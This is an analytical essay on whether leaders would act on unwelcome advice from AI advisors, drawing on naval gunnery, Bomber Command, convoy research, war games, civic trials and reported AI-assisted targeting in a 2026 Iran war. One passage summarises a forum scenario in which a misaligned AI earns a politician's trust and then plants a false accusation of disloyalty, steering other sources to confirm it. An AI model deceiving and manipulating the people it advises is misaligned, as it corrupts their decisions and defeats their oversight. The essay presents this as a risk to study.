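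An AI advisor also need not belong to a rival service. When an air force general reports that tanks are obsolete, army officers know the general would rather buy aircraft. But somebody owns the AI system, chooses its data and writes its instructions. If the air force runs a model that recommends more aircraft, the army will treat the recommendation as lobbying, whether or not it is. A joint headquarters could ask each service to put the same question to its own system. Army officers could hardly blame rivalry if the answer from their own system was also that tanks are too vulnerable. The agreement would be weaker evidence if both services had licensed the same model, or two models trained on much the same text.

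The third advantage is that an AI advisor can quickly redo its analysis for every critic, which a human dissenter can rarely do. It can rerun a supply forecast with the logistics officer's figures and again with the intelligence officer's, and show both of them which assumption changes the result. This helps when critics state their real objections. But a general whose real objection is that their branch would shrink can keep raising other ones, and answering those will not address it. A model can also produce a plausible answer to every criticism of a bad recommendation, so a commander has good reason not to be persuaded by fluent replies alone.

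A leader can question a model without going through the staff. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on an online forum, mentions a top US Army general who said that "Chat and I" had become "really close lately". But a leader still has to think of the question, and other people usually decide which databases the model can search.

They also decide what the system is for, and an AI advisor used only to find targets cannot warn that a bombing campaign will fail. In the 2026 war with Iran, the Maven targeting system combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications and generated courses of action for strike units, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), says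 the military used such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. American and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month. By July the admiral in charge had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

### A leader who distrusts his generals

China may offer the closest thing to a real test of whether a leader will listen to a machine instead of his officers. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that Xi Jinping's distrust of his commanders explains both his purges of the armed forces and the military's rapid adoption of AI.

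On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. They were the last members with substantial operational experience on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Only one of the six members Xi appointed in 2022 is left, and he made his career in discipline inspection. For evidence about AI, Lim draws on a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They concluded that China's leaders may look to AI decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

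Lim's own study examines what the armed forces say in public. It covers more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily published between January 2018 and June 2026. Lim searched the full texts for Chinese terms and found about 57,000 articles that dealt with AI, command or party control. Lim then used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to identify those that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander. There were 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

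Much of this increase reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Articles that mention AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, and the share of them insisting on the commander's authority rose from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Articles that link AI to command roughly tripled, and the share of those insisting on the commander's authority rose only slightly. The newspaper has maintained its position through the AI boom, but the raw counts overstate how much more insistent it has become.

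PLA Daily objects to letting a machine decide, on the grounds that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war. Greater accuracy would not answer that objection, because even a highly accurate AI advisor cannot stand trial for its mistakes. But a commander can accept the objection and still listen to the machine's advice.

Lim acknowledges that the keyword counts measure how often an official newspaper uses certain phrases, which cannot reveal what officers privately believe. The counts also don't directly show Xi's motives, which Lim has to infer from the purges and the purchases. Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, finds that the biographies of the purged officers mostly fit a different explanation, an effort to get the military ready for combat by 2027 and clean up the parts of it most prone to corruption. If Wuthnow is right, Xi may doubt his officers'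 honesty without wanting a machine to replace their judgment.

Even if Xi does want to bypass his officers, an AI advisor with nothing to fear from him would still depend on reports from officers who may be afraid to tell him the truth. Suppose an operation needs at least eight of ten brigades to be ready, and each has a 60 percent chance of being ready, independently of the others. The chance of having eight or more is 17 percent, and a competent advisor should object. If frightened officers report figures that imply a 90 percent chance for each brigade, the same calculation gives 93 percent, and the advisor recommends going ahead.

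Lim thinks this problem is worst in the tools meant to make up for weak commanders, because they rely on readiness reports, supply data and personnel records. Systems that work from sensors, such as those for tracking submarines, are much less exposed. PLA Daily often discusses bad data, and its uses of the Chinese phrase for data fabrication rose from 6 in 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article suggesting that the purges give officers a reason to lie and that their lies could corrupt military AI. The editors may not have seen the connection, or they may know they cannot print it.

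Whether Xi would accept dissent from an AI depends on what he disliked about the officers he removed. If he saw them as rivals, an AI has an advantage. It cannot build a faction or embarrass him in a meeting, and he could hear its warning in private and later present the change of plan as his own idea. If he disliked the warnings themselves, an AI has no advantage over the generals. Some analysts think Zhang and Liu told Xi that the military could not learn to fight joint operations on a political timetable, though the reasons for their removal remain uncertain. An AI advisor that assessed the same training records honestly might well reach the same conclusion.

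An AI advisor would also be much easier to silence than a general. Removing Zhang and Liu required a public announcement and left the post of chief of the Joint Staff Department vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. Changing a model's instructions might take an afternoon, and hardly anyone outside a small technical team would know that it had objected. A dismissed general can still remember his advice and tell his friends about it, but officials can delete a model's objections along with its settings. This is also true in a democracy, although a legislature or court may be able to demand the records.

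### How much influence a trusted advisor would have

Writers on the long-term risks of AI disagree widely about how much influence AI advisors will have. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes they could help the world avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress speeds up dramatically. This would happen if people trusted their advisors, the advisors deserved that trust because they used reliable methods to find the truth, and different advisors and their users could trust one another's reasoning. If the danger were real, advisors everywhere would then warn of it, and people could act together because each would know that the others had heard the same warning.

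In one of Goldhaber's scenarios, the warning spreads through the public until a large majority wants the race to stop. In another, rival governments consult their own advisors about a standoff in which each is tempted to sabotage the others' AI systems. Because each government understands the dangers and knows that its rivals do too, they can find an agreement that leaves everyone better off. These advisors would contradict some of the most powerful institutions in the world. Goldhaber insists that nobody should build them to argue for a particular policy, because people would stop trusting an advisor if someone had chosen its conclusion in advance.

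Goldhaber also gives reasons for doubt. AI advisors might reinforce what each user already believes, and it may be too hard to check whether their advice is wise. AI companies have an incentive to play down catastrophic risks, and many groups will advertise their systems as truthful whether or not they are. A more basic difficulty is that the argument assumes institutions will trust the advisors, when an institution may withhold its trust precisely because the advice is unwelcome.

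*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how people could come to trust an AI advisor. In its main example, a politician dismisses an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, the AI helps rescue the politician's reputation, and the politician learns to listen when it objects. Later the AI falsely reports that a longtime human advisor is disloyal. A think tank report, remarks by the chief of staff and letters from voters all seem to confirm this, but the same AI has influenced all of them. The politician believes the lie because trusting the AI has helped so many times before.

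The post warns about AI systems with bad aims, but an honest advisor could gain influence in much the same way. Unlike many generals, the politician in the story has learned to take unwelcome advice seriously, but can no longer tell when that advice is good or bad.

A commenter on the post replied that AI systems would probably have about as much influence as technical advisors do now. These advisors often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and politicians sometimes trust them too much and sometimes too little, but democracies have survived this. The post's writer answered that a technical advisor rarely influences everyone else around the leader, and the leader still does most of the thinking. An AI would be both a top advisor and an executive assistant, summarizing the documents and conversations through which the leader learns about the world.

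The writer and the commenter turned out to have been imagining different machines. The writer had in mind systems that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and speed up AI research a hundredfold. The commenter agreed that leaders would be tempted to defer to such systems on every question of strategy, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for deference to competence. Today's models fall short of that description, so for now the comparison with technical advisors is probably the better one. That comparison gives little reason to expect that AI dissent would be heard, since armed forces have ignored many technical advisors.

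Good AI advice might also get little attention. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have had little influence on governments, and leaders often ignore economists. Some people who build forecasting tools expect strategic advice from AI systems to be ignored too, at least at first. Accuracy does little to make an advisor popular, and a forecast often does not match the decision a leader has to make. For example, a minister who learns that the chance of war is 12 percent still has to decide where to send a brigade.

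But a prediction market produces only a number, whereas an AI advisor can explain its forecast, apply it to the brigade and draft the orders. People who use it for routine work also have many chances to see it proved right. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people who come to trust an AI through routine work will also trust its unwelcome advice. A commander who relies on a model for supply tables might believe its warning about the campaign, or might trust it only on supply tables.

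### Advice that people follow too readily

People can also extend their trust in AI to work that does not deserve it. A commenter on the forum post describes a British case in which police banned Israeli fans from a soccer match. The police cited evidence that an AI system had made up, including an earlier visit by the team that never happened. The local police chief stepped down. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, reports on an analysis that a person wrote using an AI model's false claims.

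The most serious case in which critics allege over-reliance on AI is the US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

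Press reports agree that the intelligence was out of date. The US military had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility, though commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an American analyst noticed in 2019, seven years before the strike, that the site had changed, and recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times without correcting the database, and the analyst's warning never reached a commander.

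Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly disregarded them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said this contributed directly to the Minab school strike.

AI's role is more contested. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. By September, however, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had found reliance on AI-assisted targeting to be a contributing cause, alongside old intelligence and images. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*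 (2026), some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data and for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Bloomberg reported in October, according to EconoTimes, that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have relied too heavily on AI, because people can approve a target without examining it. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

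If these accounts are accurate, some people involved in the Minab strike trusted software too much, taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound, while others trusted it too little, ignoring warnings it did give. It is unclear from the reports whether the alerts came from Maven or another program, or whether they involved AI at all, since a simple check of dates could have produced them. One possible explanation is selective adherence, in which the officers accepted the target recommendations because they suited their plans and ignored the alerts because heeding them meant slowing down. That would count against the idea that people listen to machines where they ignore human dissenters, because neither the analyst's note nor the software's alerts stopped the strike.

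Lack of time is another possible explanation. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told MyJoyOnline that putting speed and scale first leaves very little time to verify targets. This is surely true in the middle of a battle, but it is less convincing for the first day of a war that the United States and Israel chose to start, because planners could have begun checking targets before the first missile was launched. At an hour per target, 125 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a working day.

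The Pentagon began investigating the strike in March and interviewed service members involved in it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the findings would stay secret until after the midterm elections on November 3. The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, so most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software or to protect it.

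Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied existing military tasks. Armed forces rarely ask for tools that help prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not build them. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whoever made the decision. The US military may not have the records to do that. A spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without such records, nobody can tell whether officers do better when they follow the software or override it.

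## Does strong evidence win? Cases in which analysts contradicted military practice

Good records would show whether officers or their software had been right, but leaders might still not act on them. Since 1900, officers and scientists have several times measured or simulated an established military practice and found that it was failing. Their superiors took some of their advice within months and some after years, and never took the rest. The reasons for these different outcomes matter here because an AI advisor with strong evidence would be in much the same position.

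### Continuous-aim gunfire

Until 1898 a naval gunner estimated the range, fixed the barrel at the matching angle and waited for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target. He had to fire slightly early to allow for his reaction time. In 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit its sails twice in total.

The historian Elting Morison gave these figures in a lecture on innovation printed in Engineering and Science (1950). In 1898 Captain Percy Scott of the Royal Navy noticed on a rough day that his most accurate gunner was turning the elevating wheel back and forth to follow the target. Scott changed the gears so that any gunner could do this easily, and remounted the telescopic sight, which had been recoiling into the gunner's eye. He also had his crews practice daily on a small moving target. Six years after the lightship test,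 one American gunner using the new method hit a 75-by-25-foot target 15 times in a minute at the same range.

William Sims, a US Navy lieutenant, learned the method from Scott in China in 1900 and tried it on his own ship. Over two years he sent Washington 13 reports with firing records, descriptions of the training and an explanation of why most American gear needed changes. The Bureau of Navigation and the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the equipment he was criticizing, both filed the reports without replying. Sims then adopted a deliberately shocking tone and sent copies to other officers. The head of the Bureau of Ordnance answered that American equipment was as good as British, that any fault must lie in the training on the ships, and that continuous aim was impossible.

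The bureau had tested the last point and found that five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not compensate for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. But it ran the test on land, at the Washington Navy Yard, where the men had to swing the heavy barrel themselves. At sea, the barrel's inertia tends to keep it pointing the same way while the ship rolls around it, so the crew has much less work to do. Ships were already shooting this way when the bureau declared it impossible. Still, the bureau had test data of its own, and an official who read both sets of papers without going to sea might reasonably have believed the bureau.

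In November 1901 Sims wrote directly to President Theodore Roosevelt. In Morison's account, Roosevelt's intervention broke the deadlock, which supports the naval strategist Alfred Mahan's view that no military service can reform itself. Two letters from that year suggest that Roosevelt was less convinced than this implies. In *Letter from William S. Cowles to Theodore Roosevelt* (1901), Cowles, a naval officer and the president's brother-in-law, returned Sims's papers and called him an alarmist who deserved encouragement. In *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to William Sowden Sims* (1901), written ten days later, the president told Sims that he was too pessimistic about American ships but thanked him for his suggestions. According to the Naval War College Archives' *William S. Sims papers*, Roosevelt brought Sims home in 1902 after the Atlantic Fleet had shot badly in target practice. He made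 Sims Inspector of Target Practice, a post Sims held for more than six years.

Sims also had more help inside the Navy than accounts of him as a lone rebel suggest. Hone (2013), in *A WWI Naval Officer's Story*, writes that the admiral commanding the Asiatic Fleet made sure Sims's papers reached Washington, that a friend advised him on the letter to Roosevelt, and that the head of the Bureau of Navigation arranged his appointment. As Assistant Secretary of the Navy, Roosevelt had already read Sims's reports from Paris. Blackley (2023), in *Laying the Groundwork for Sims*, gives much of the credit for modernizing the Navy to Albert Niblack, who was Inspector of Target Practice before Sims. *Gunnery and Turret Design* (1921) dates the first real start on systematic gunnery training to instructions of September 1900, before most of Sims's reports, though it also describes a great deal of opposition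 from officers.

Morison thinks the opponents honestly disbelieved the figures, identified with the existing equipment and wanted to preserve the Navy's way of life. The new method did upset that way of life, because gunnery officers, whom the Navy had taken lightly, became some of the most important people on a ship and rose on the promotion lists. Few people question the gunnery of a winning side, and the Navy had just beaten Spain with the old method, although only 121 of its 9,500 shots in that war (1.3 percent) hit anything.

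### The Butt Report

In 1941 Britain had few ways to attack Germany except by bombing it at night, and it judged the results largely from the crews' own reports. Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, asked David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on his staff, to check the reports against photographs taken from the bombers. According to the history blog Combined Bomber Offensive (2015), Butt examined 650 photographs from 100 raids and finished on August 18. Of the aircraft recorded as bombing targets in Germany, one in four had come within five miles of them. Over the industrial Ruhr it was one in ten, and on moonless or hazy nights one in fifteen. Five miles was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers almost 79 square miles.

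Butt's evidence quickly reached Churchill and Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, who had agreed to the study. Churchill wrote to Portal that it was "an awful thought" that perhaps three quarters of the bombs went astray. Bomber Command's senior officers questioned whether the photographs were representative, but this time the prime minister supported the dissenting analysts from the start.

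The report changed how Britain bombed. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describes better navigation and bombing techniques, but finds a more profound effect on how people thought about bombing. Crews who could not find a factory could aim at something larger, and from February 1942 Bomber Command's main targets were whole cities. Better navigation took time. According to the Government of Canada's official history, a new radio aid called Gee could locate a crew only to within a diamond three to four miles long and half a mile wide. When 69 aircraft set out to bomb Cologne using Gee alone on April 22, 1942, some of their bombs fell on the city and others as far as ten miles away.

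Grand Logistics (2018), another history blog, uses the report to argue that Britain should have built fewer bombers. A Lancaster bomber cost as much as five Spitfire fighters, and British forces without enough air support had lost in Norway, France, Greece and Singapore. In September 1941, a month after the report, Portal instead proposed a force of 4,000 heavy bombers.

Butt's photographs could not settle that argument, because he had measured where the bombs fell and not what else the money could have bought. His evidence ruled out only the belief that the crews were hitting their targets, so Churchill and Portal could accept every figure in the report and still choose the remedies that let Bomber Command keep its mission. Someone who expects evidence to change an institution has to ask which conclusions it rules out.

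### Convoys and gun turrets

During the Second World War, British civilian scientists began to analyze military operations statistically, a practice called operational research. They used records of past losses to advise both the Royal Navy and Bomber Command. The Navy followed their advice on the size of convoys, but Bomber Command kept the gun turrets that the scientists wanted to remove.

Patrick Blackett, a physicist, led this work at the Admiralty from 1942. The Admiralty preferred convoys of about 40 merchant ships and forbade any with more than 60, because a large convoy seemed to offer submarines a large target. Blackett's group studied the records for 1941 and 1942. By his later account, convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5 percent of their ships and convoys averaging 54 had lost 1.1 percent, or about 0.8 ships per small convoy and 0.6 per large one. Larger convoys did not lose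 more ships, so sailing in bigger groups seemed to make each ship safer.

The group could also explain the pattern, which made it harder to dismiss as a coincidence. Submarines were not much more likely to find a large convoy than a small one, and a submarine that got past the escorts could sink only a limited number of ships before it had to withdraw. Escorts guard a convoy's perimeter, which grows by only about 41 percent when the convoy doubles in size. If two convoys of 40 ships with six escorts each merged into one of 80 ships with twelve escorts, the gaps between the escorts would shrink by almost 30 percent.

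The Admiralty accepted the argument for larger convoys in the spring of 1943, and convoys grew until one in 1944 had more than 160 ships. Losses fell steeply in 1943, but more escorts and long-range aircraft arrived at about the same time, so nobody can say how much the larger convoys contributed. Larger convoys needed no new equipment, freed escorts the Navy badly needed, and served its existing aim of getting ships across the Atlantic.

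In Dyson (2006), *A Failure of Intelligence*, Freeman Dyson recalls joining Bomber Command's operational research section in July 1943, at 19. The command believed that crews became safer with experience. Dyson compared experienced and inexperienced crews on each operation and found that they were equally likely to die. In the second part of the essay, also in MIT Technology Review, he writes that the command never accepted this result.

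Dyson and his colleague Reuben Smeed concluded that gunners did little to defend a bomber at night. They wanted to remove two gun turrets from each aircraft and cut the crew from seven to five. 429 Squadron's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command* reproduces an insider's estimate that the lighter bombers could have flown 50 miles an hour faster. German controllers on the ground had to direct fighters into the stream of bombers before it reached its target, so the extra speed would have given them less time. Even if the Germans had shot down as many bombers, the smaller crews would have reduced the number of men lost by 29 percent.

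Bomber Command kept the turrets. Dyson blames the head of his section, who he says never seriously pressed the commander, Arthur Harris, on removing them. If so, the proposal may have stalled among the staff before Harris had to reject it. It also contradicted the belief that gallant gunners protected their crewmates.

But the case for removing turrets was weaker than the case for larger convoys. Large convoys had already sailed, so Blackett could compare them with small ones, whereas Dyson had no group of Lancasters without turrets to use as a comparison. He inferred that the guns were useless because practice did not help the gunners, but the guns might have kept some fighters at a distance regardless of the gunners' skill. The unarmed Mosquito bomber did have a much lower loss rate, but it was also much faster than a Lancaster without turrets would have been.

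The analysts had also missed that many German fighters carried guns that fired upward, so a pilot could fly underneath a bomber and shoot it down before the crew saw him. In a recorded interview, Dyson calls this the section's own failure, because it discovered the guns only after the war. Knowing about them earlier would have helped explain why neither gunners nor experience made much difference. Harris could have settled the question of the turrets without trusting a 19-year-old, by removing them from a few squadrons' bombers and comparing those squadrons' losses with the rest.

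Blackett had less success when his numbers contradicted a strategy. In March 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, estimated that bombing could make about a third of Germany's population homeless by mid-1943. Blackett and another government scientist, Henry Tizard, each objected that the estimate was several times too high. They were right, but the bombing went ahead. Dyson says that Bomber Command needed somebody to tell it that its basic strategy was wrong, and that nobody did. Blackett and Tizard came close, but they wrote to people in Whitehall who had already chosen to believe Cherwell.

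### Two war games

The SIGMA games were a series of Pentagon simulations of a growing war in Vietnam. SIGMA II took place in late summer 1964, a few months before the United States began sustained bombing of the North. Kempster (1985) calls it an "accurate forecast of failure in Vietnam." According to the Hoover Institution, the players in the series included senior officials such as McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

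Bombing North Vietnam did not work in the war games. War on the Rocks reports that in 1964 their director wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb "any quantity of punishment" that South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids. Another conclusion, from an earlier game that year, was that the plan would need strong support from Congress and the American public. The bombing campaign began in March 1965 and lasted more than three years without making North Vietnam give up the war. The Hoover Institution finds little evidence that the games influenced policy, and H. R. McMaster, a retired general and historian of these decisions, said at a Hoover event that the administration ignored the games' conclusions.

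It may be wrong to say that all the policymakers ignored the analysts. In February 1965 Bundy advised President Lyndon Johnson to begin a policy of sustained reprisals against North Vietnam. He put the chance of success between 25 and 75 percent, and said the policy would be worthwhile even if it failed, because nobody could then accuse the United States of not having tried. A better forecast would not have changed his advice much, since it did not depend on the bombing working.

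A game is also much easier to dismiss than a photograph. In SIGMA, North Vietnam withstood the bombing because the people playing North Vietnam and the officials running the game decided that it would. Whether it would do so in reality was the point in dispute. LeMay could believe that heavier bombing would break the North Vietnamese, and the game could not show that he was wrong. The director's remark was about South Vietnam's small forces, so it was still possible to hope that the US Air Force would do better.

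Thirty-eight years later, the $250 million exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 tested new American ideas about war, including effects-based operations, which plans attacks according to their expected effects on the enemy's whole system of fighting and governing. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the enemy commander. According to the website OODA Loop, he decided early in the exercise to strike first at a fleet of 16 American warships and amphibious vessels. The attack sank most of the fleet, but the organizers restored the ships and carried on.

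Restarting made sense because thousands of real troops were waiting to practice their part, but the rules that followed are harder to defend. The organizers ordered Van Riper's side to switch on its air defense radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and not to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. He publicly called the exercise rigged. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), dated August 12, lists limits on the opposing side's freedom of action that could affect the evaluation of the new ideas. According to the official postmortem, these constraints eventually scripted the end of the exercise and ensured an American victory. Getting the postmortem partly declassified took eleven years and reviews by five agencies (National Security Archive, 2024).

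The command that ran the exercise saw it differently. In *Millennium Challenge 2002*, Myers (2002), one of the command's analysts, argued that new enemies would not wait while the United States adapted at its Cold War pace, and that it needed lessons from deliberate experiments. Van Riper would probably have agreed, but he complained that an experiment cannot teach its organizers much if they can cancel a bad result.

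The command kept using effects-based operations until 2008, when General James Mattis, another Marine, who by then led the command, ordered it to stop. He did so partly because similar ideas had worked badly for Israel in Lebanon in 2006. Van Riper's side won the argument, but only after a sympathetic general took over and there was new evidence from another country's war.

### City governments and Brazilian mayors

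These episodes are famous, which makes them poor evidence about what usually happens. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studies a much more ordinary setting. Thirty US cities had worked with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate with people, such as a reworded letter about an unpaid bill. They ran 73 randomized trials between 2015 and 2019. According to a policy brief by DellaVigna and colleagues, the researchers later asked the 67 city departments involved whether they had adopted the changes they had tested.

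The cities had adopted the tested message in 27 percent of cases. According to Collins in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, they adopted the new message 25 percent of the time when it seemed to do worse than the old one, 25 percent when it seemed to do better but the difference could have been chance, and 30 percent when it was clearly better. Collins's self-described cynical explanation is that running trials is fashionable but putting the results into practice isn't.

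The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had tested a change to something it already sent. Somebody could paste the better wording into a letter that went out every year, whereas somebody had to remember to send a new letter again the following year. Cost does not seem to explain this, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. The experts and practitioners they surveyed had expected evidence to matter more than it did.

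The size of a trial's effect may matter more than these numbers suggest, and the study is too small to show that it is irrelevant. Adoption rose from 17 percent for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 percent for the third with the largest. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 24 trials in each group, the true gap could be anything from roughly zero to 45 percentage points.

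These city departments had volunteered for the trials, and nobody had a career or a doctrine at stake in the wording of a letter, yet they left almost three quarters of the tested messages unused. So an armed force may fail to act on a good recommendation without being hostile to it. Its staff may agree with the advice and still follow last year's procedure.

Research from Brazil is more encouraging. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran experiments with 2,150 municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued studies with larger samples more, but did not distinguish between research from rich and poor countries.

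In the other experiment, the researchers invited mayors to a session at a national convention on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Officials also received a printed summary, according to Columbia Business School. Fifteen to 24 months later, municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters if their officials had attended, an increase of a third. That implies a rise from about 30 to 40 percent, so roughly one in ten of the municipalities that attended sent letters because of the session.

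The researchers had chosen advice that was easy to adopt. A reminder letter is cheap and simple, brings in money, and leaves no one in the town hall worse off. The officials who heard the advice could also order the letters themselves, whereas Sims and Dyson each had to get past several layers of people who could refuse.

### Four features compared

The table compares the cases on four features that might explain why leaders accept or reject evidence. The ratings are rough judgments.

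| Advice | Strength of evidence | Powerful sponsor | Threat to the organization's purpose | Fit with existing routines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous-aim gunfire | Strong, from firing at sea | None at first, then the president | Low, but a threat to status and equipment | Poor | Rejected, then adopted |
| Butt Report: improve accuracy | Strong | Prime minister | Low | Fairly good | Adopted |
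| Butt Report: build fewer bombers | Indirect | None strong enough | High | Poor | Rejected |
| Larger convoys | Strong, with an explanation | Admiralty leaders, once persuaded | Low | Good | Adopted |
| Bombers without turrets | Indirect | None | Low, but a threat to gunners | Poor | Never seriously considered |
| SIGMA: bombing will fail | A simulation | None | High | Poor | No visible effect |
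| Millennium Challenge: concepts are flawed | One exercise | None until 2008 | High for the command running it | Poor | Rejected, partly adopted later |
| US city trials | Varied | City departments | Low | Varied | 27 percent adopted |
| Brazilian reminder letters | Strong | The mayor | Low | Good | Use rose by 10 points |

The features tend to occur together, so a simple count would not show which matter. For example, advice that threatens an organization's purpose usually also fits its routines badly and has trouble finding a sponsor. Cases where one feature changed and the others mostly stayed the same are more useful.

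Sims's case isolates the effect of a powerful sponsor fairly well. His evidence was already good in 1901 and his method was just as disruptive in 1902, but by then President Roosevelt had taken an interest. The Atlantic Fleet's bad shooting had also weakened the case against Sims's method, so Roosevelt should not get all the credit. The causes are similarly hard to separate in Millennium Challenge, where a new commander and new evidence from Lebanon arrived together.

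The influence of the Butt Report's photographs also depended on the purpose they were used for. The same readers used them to improve bombing but not to question how much of it Britain should do. Similarly, Blackett was a competent analyst in both arguments, but he persuaded the Admiralty about convoys and not the government about bombing. The comparison is imperfect because he could point to actual convoys, whereas the argument over bombing German cities was about the future, and because Cherwell, his opponent on bombing, was Churchill's friend.

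The city trials are the best evidence on routines, because there are 73 of them and none threatened anybody's purpose. They suggest that a small practical obstacle can stop a good idea even when nobody opposes it.

Strong evidence seems close to necessary for changing a practice that works against an organization's own aims, but it is rarely enough. The best-supported advice in the table eventually prevailed, usually with help from someone powerful. None of these cases shows evidence alone persuading an organization to give up its main purpose.

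### The dissenters nobody remembers

People still tell the story of Sims because he was right. An officer who sent Washington 13 reports on a useless gun sight would probably have been forgotten. The four military episodes therefore cannot show how often armed forces reject good advice, or whether they reject advice too readily in general.

Famous cases of rejected advice can be misleading because historians may write only about the rejections that were mistaken. Suppose that 100 officers each propose a change and 20 of the proposals are good. If their superiors reject half of the good proposals and 90 percent of the bad ones, they make 10 mistaken rejections and 72 correct ones, so almost 88 percent of their rejections are correct.

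Historians have also written less about bad advice that leaders accepted because it came with numbers. Cherwell's estimate of how many Germans bombing could make homeless was wrong, but it was quantitative, came from a scientist and had the prime minister's support. It also suited what Bomber Command already wanted to do, and it was ideal by most of the features in the table.

Researchers could study armed forces as DellaVigna and colleagues studied cities, starting with a complete list of recommendations, including the dull and mistaken ones. A good place to begin would be the chapter on Bomber Command from 1941 to 1945 in the Royal Air Force's official history of its operational research. Researchers could list every recommendation the command's operational research section made in a given year, judge how good the evidence was at the time without looking at the result, and then find out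 what the command did.

### What an AI advisor would have on its side

An AI advisor could often match the strength of Butt's evidence. A system with access to strike reports and satellite images could repeat his comparison every morning, whereas Butt needed weeks to examine 650 photographs. It could also have told the Bureau of Ordnance that a gun on dry land does not behave like a gun at sea. It would do worse on a question like the one in SIGMA. It could play ten thousand games in a night, but they would be no more convincing than one game if they all assumed that the enemy would not give in.

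An AI advisor would have no sponsor. Sims had an admiral who forwarded his reports, friends who advised him and a president who remembered his name. He could also go over his superiors' heads, and few commanders would tolerate software that did the same. An AI advisor's tone might make up for some of this. Sims admitted that he wanted "scalps", and Morison thinks his militant tone made it hard for self-respecting opponents to give in. A commander can accept a machine's calmly presented figures without appearing to lose to a lieutenant.

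Advice that threatens an organization's purpose does so no matter who gives it. If an AI advisor had told Portal in 1941 to build fewer bombers, the Royal Air Force would have had as much to lose as if Butt had said it.

An AI advisor could have its clearest advantage in using existing routines. Its warning can appear in the supply estimate or intelligence summary that the staff already prepares every day, much as a city can put better wording into a letter it already sends. But the recommended action may still be unfamiliar. If the daily summary advised a bomber squadron to remove its turrets, the squadron would still have to make that change to its aircraft.

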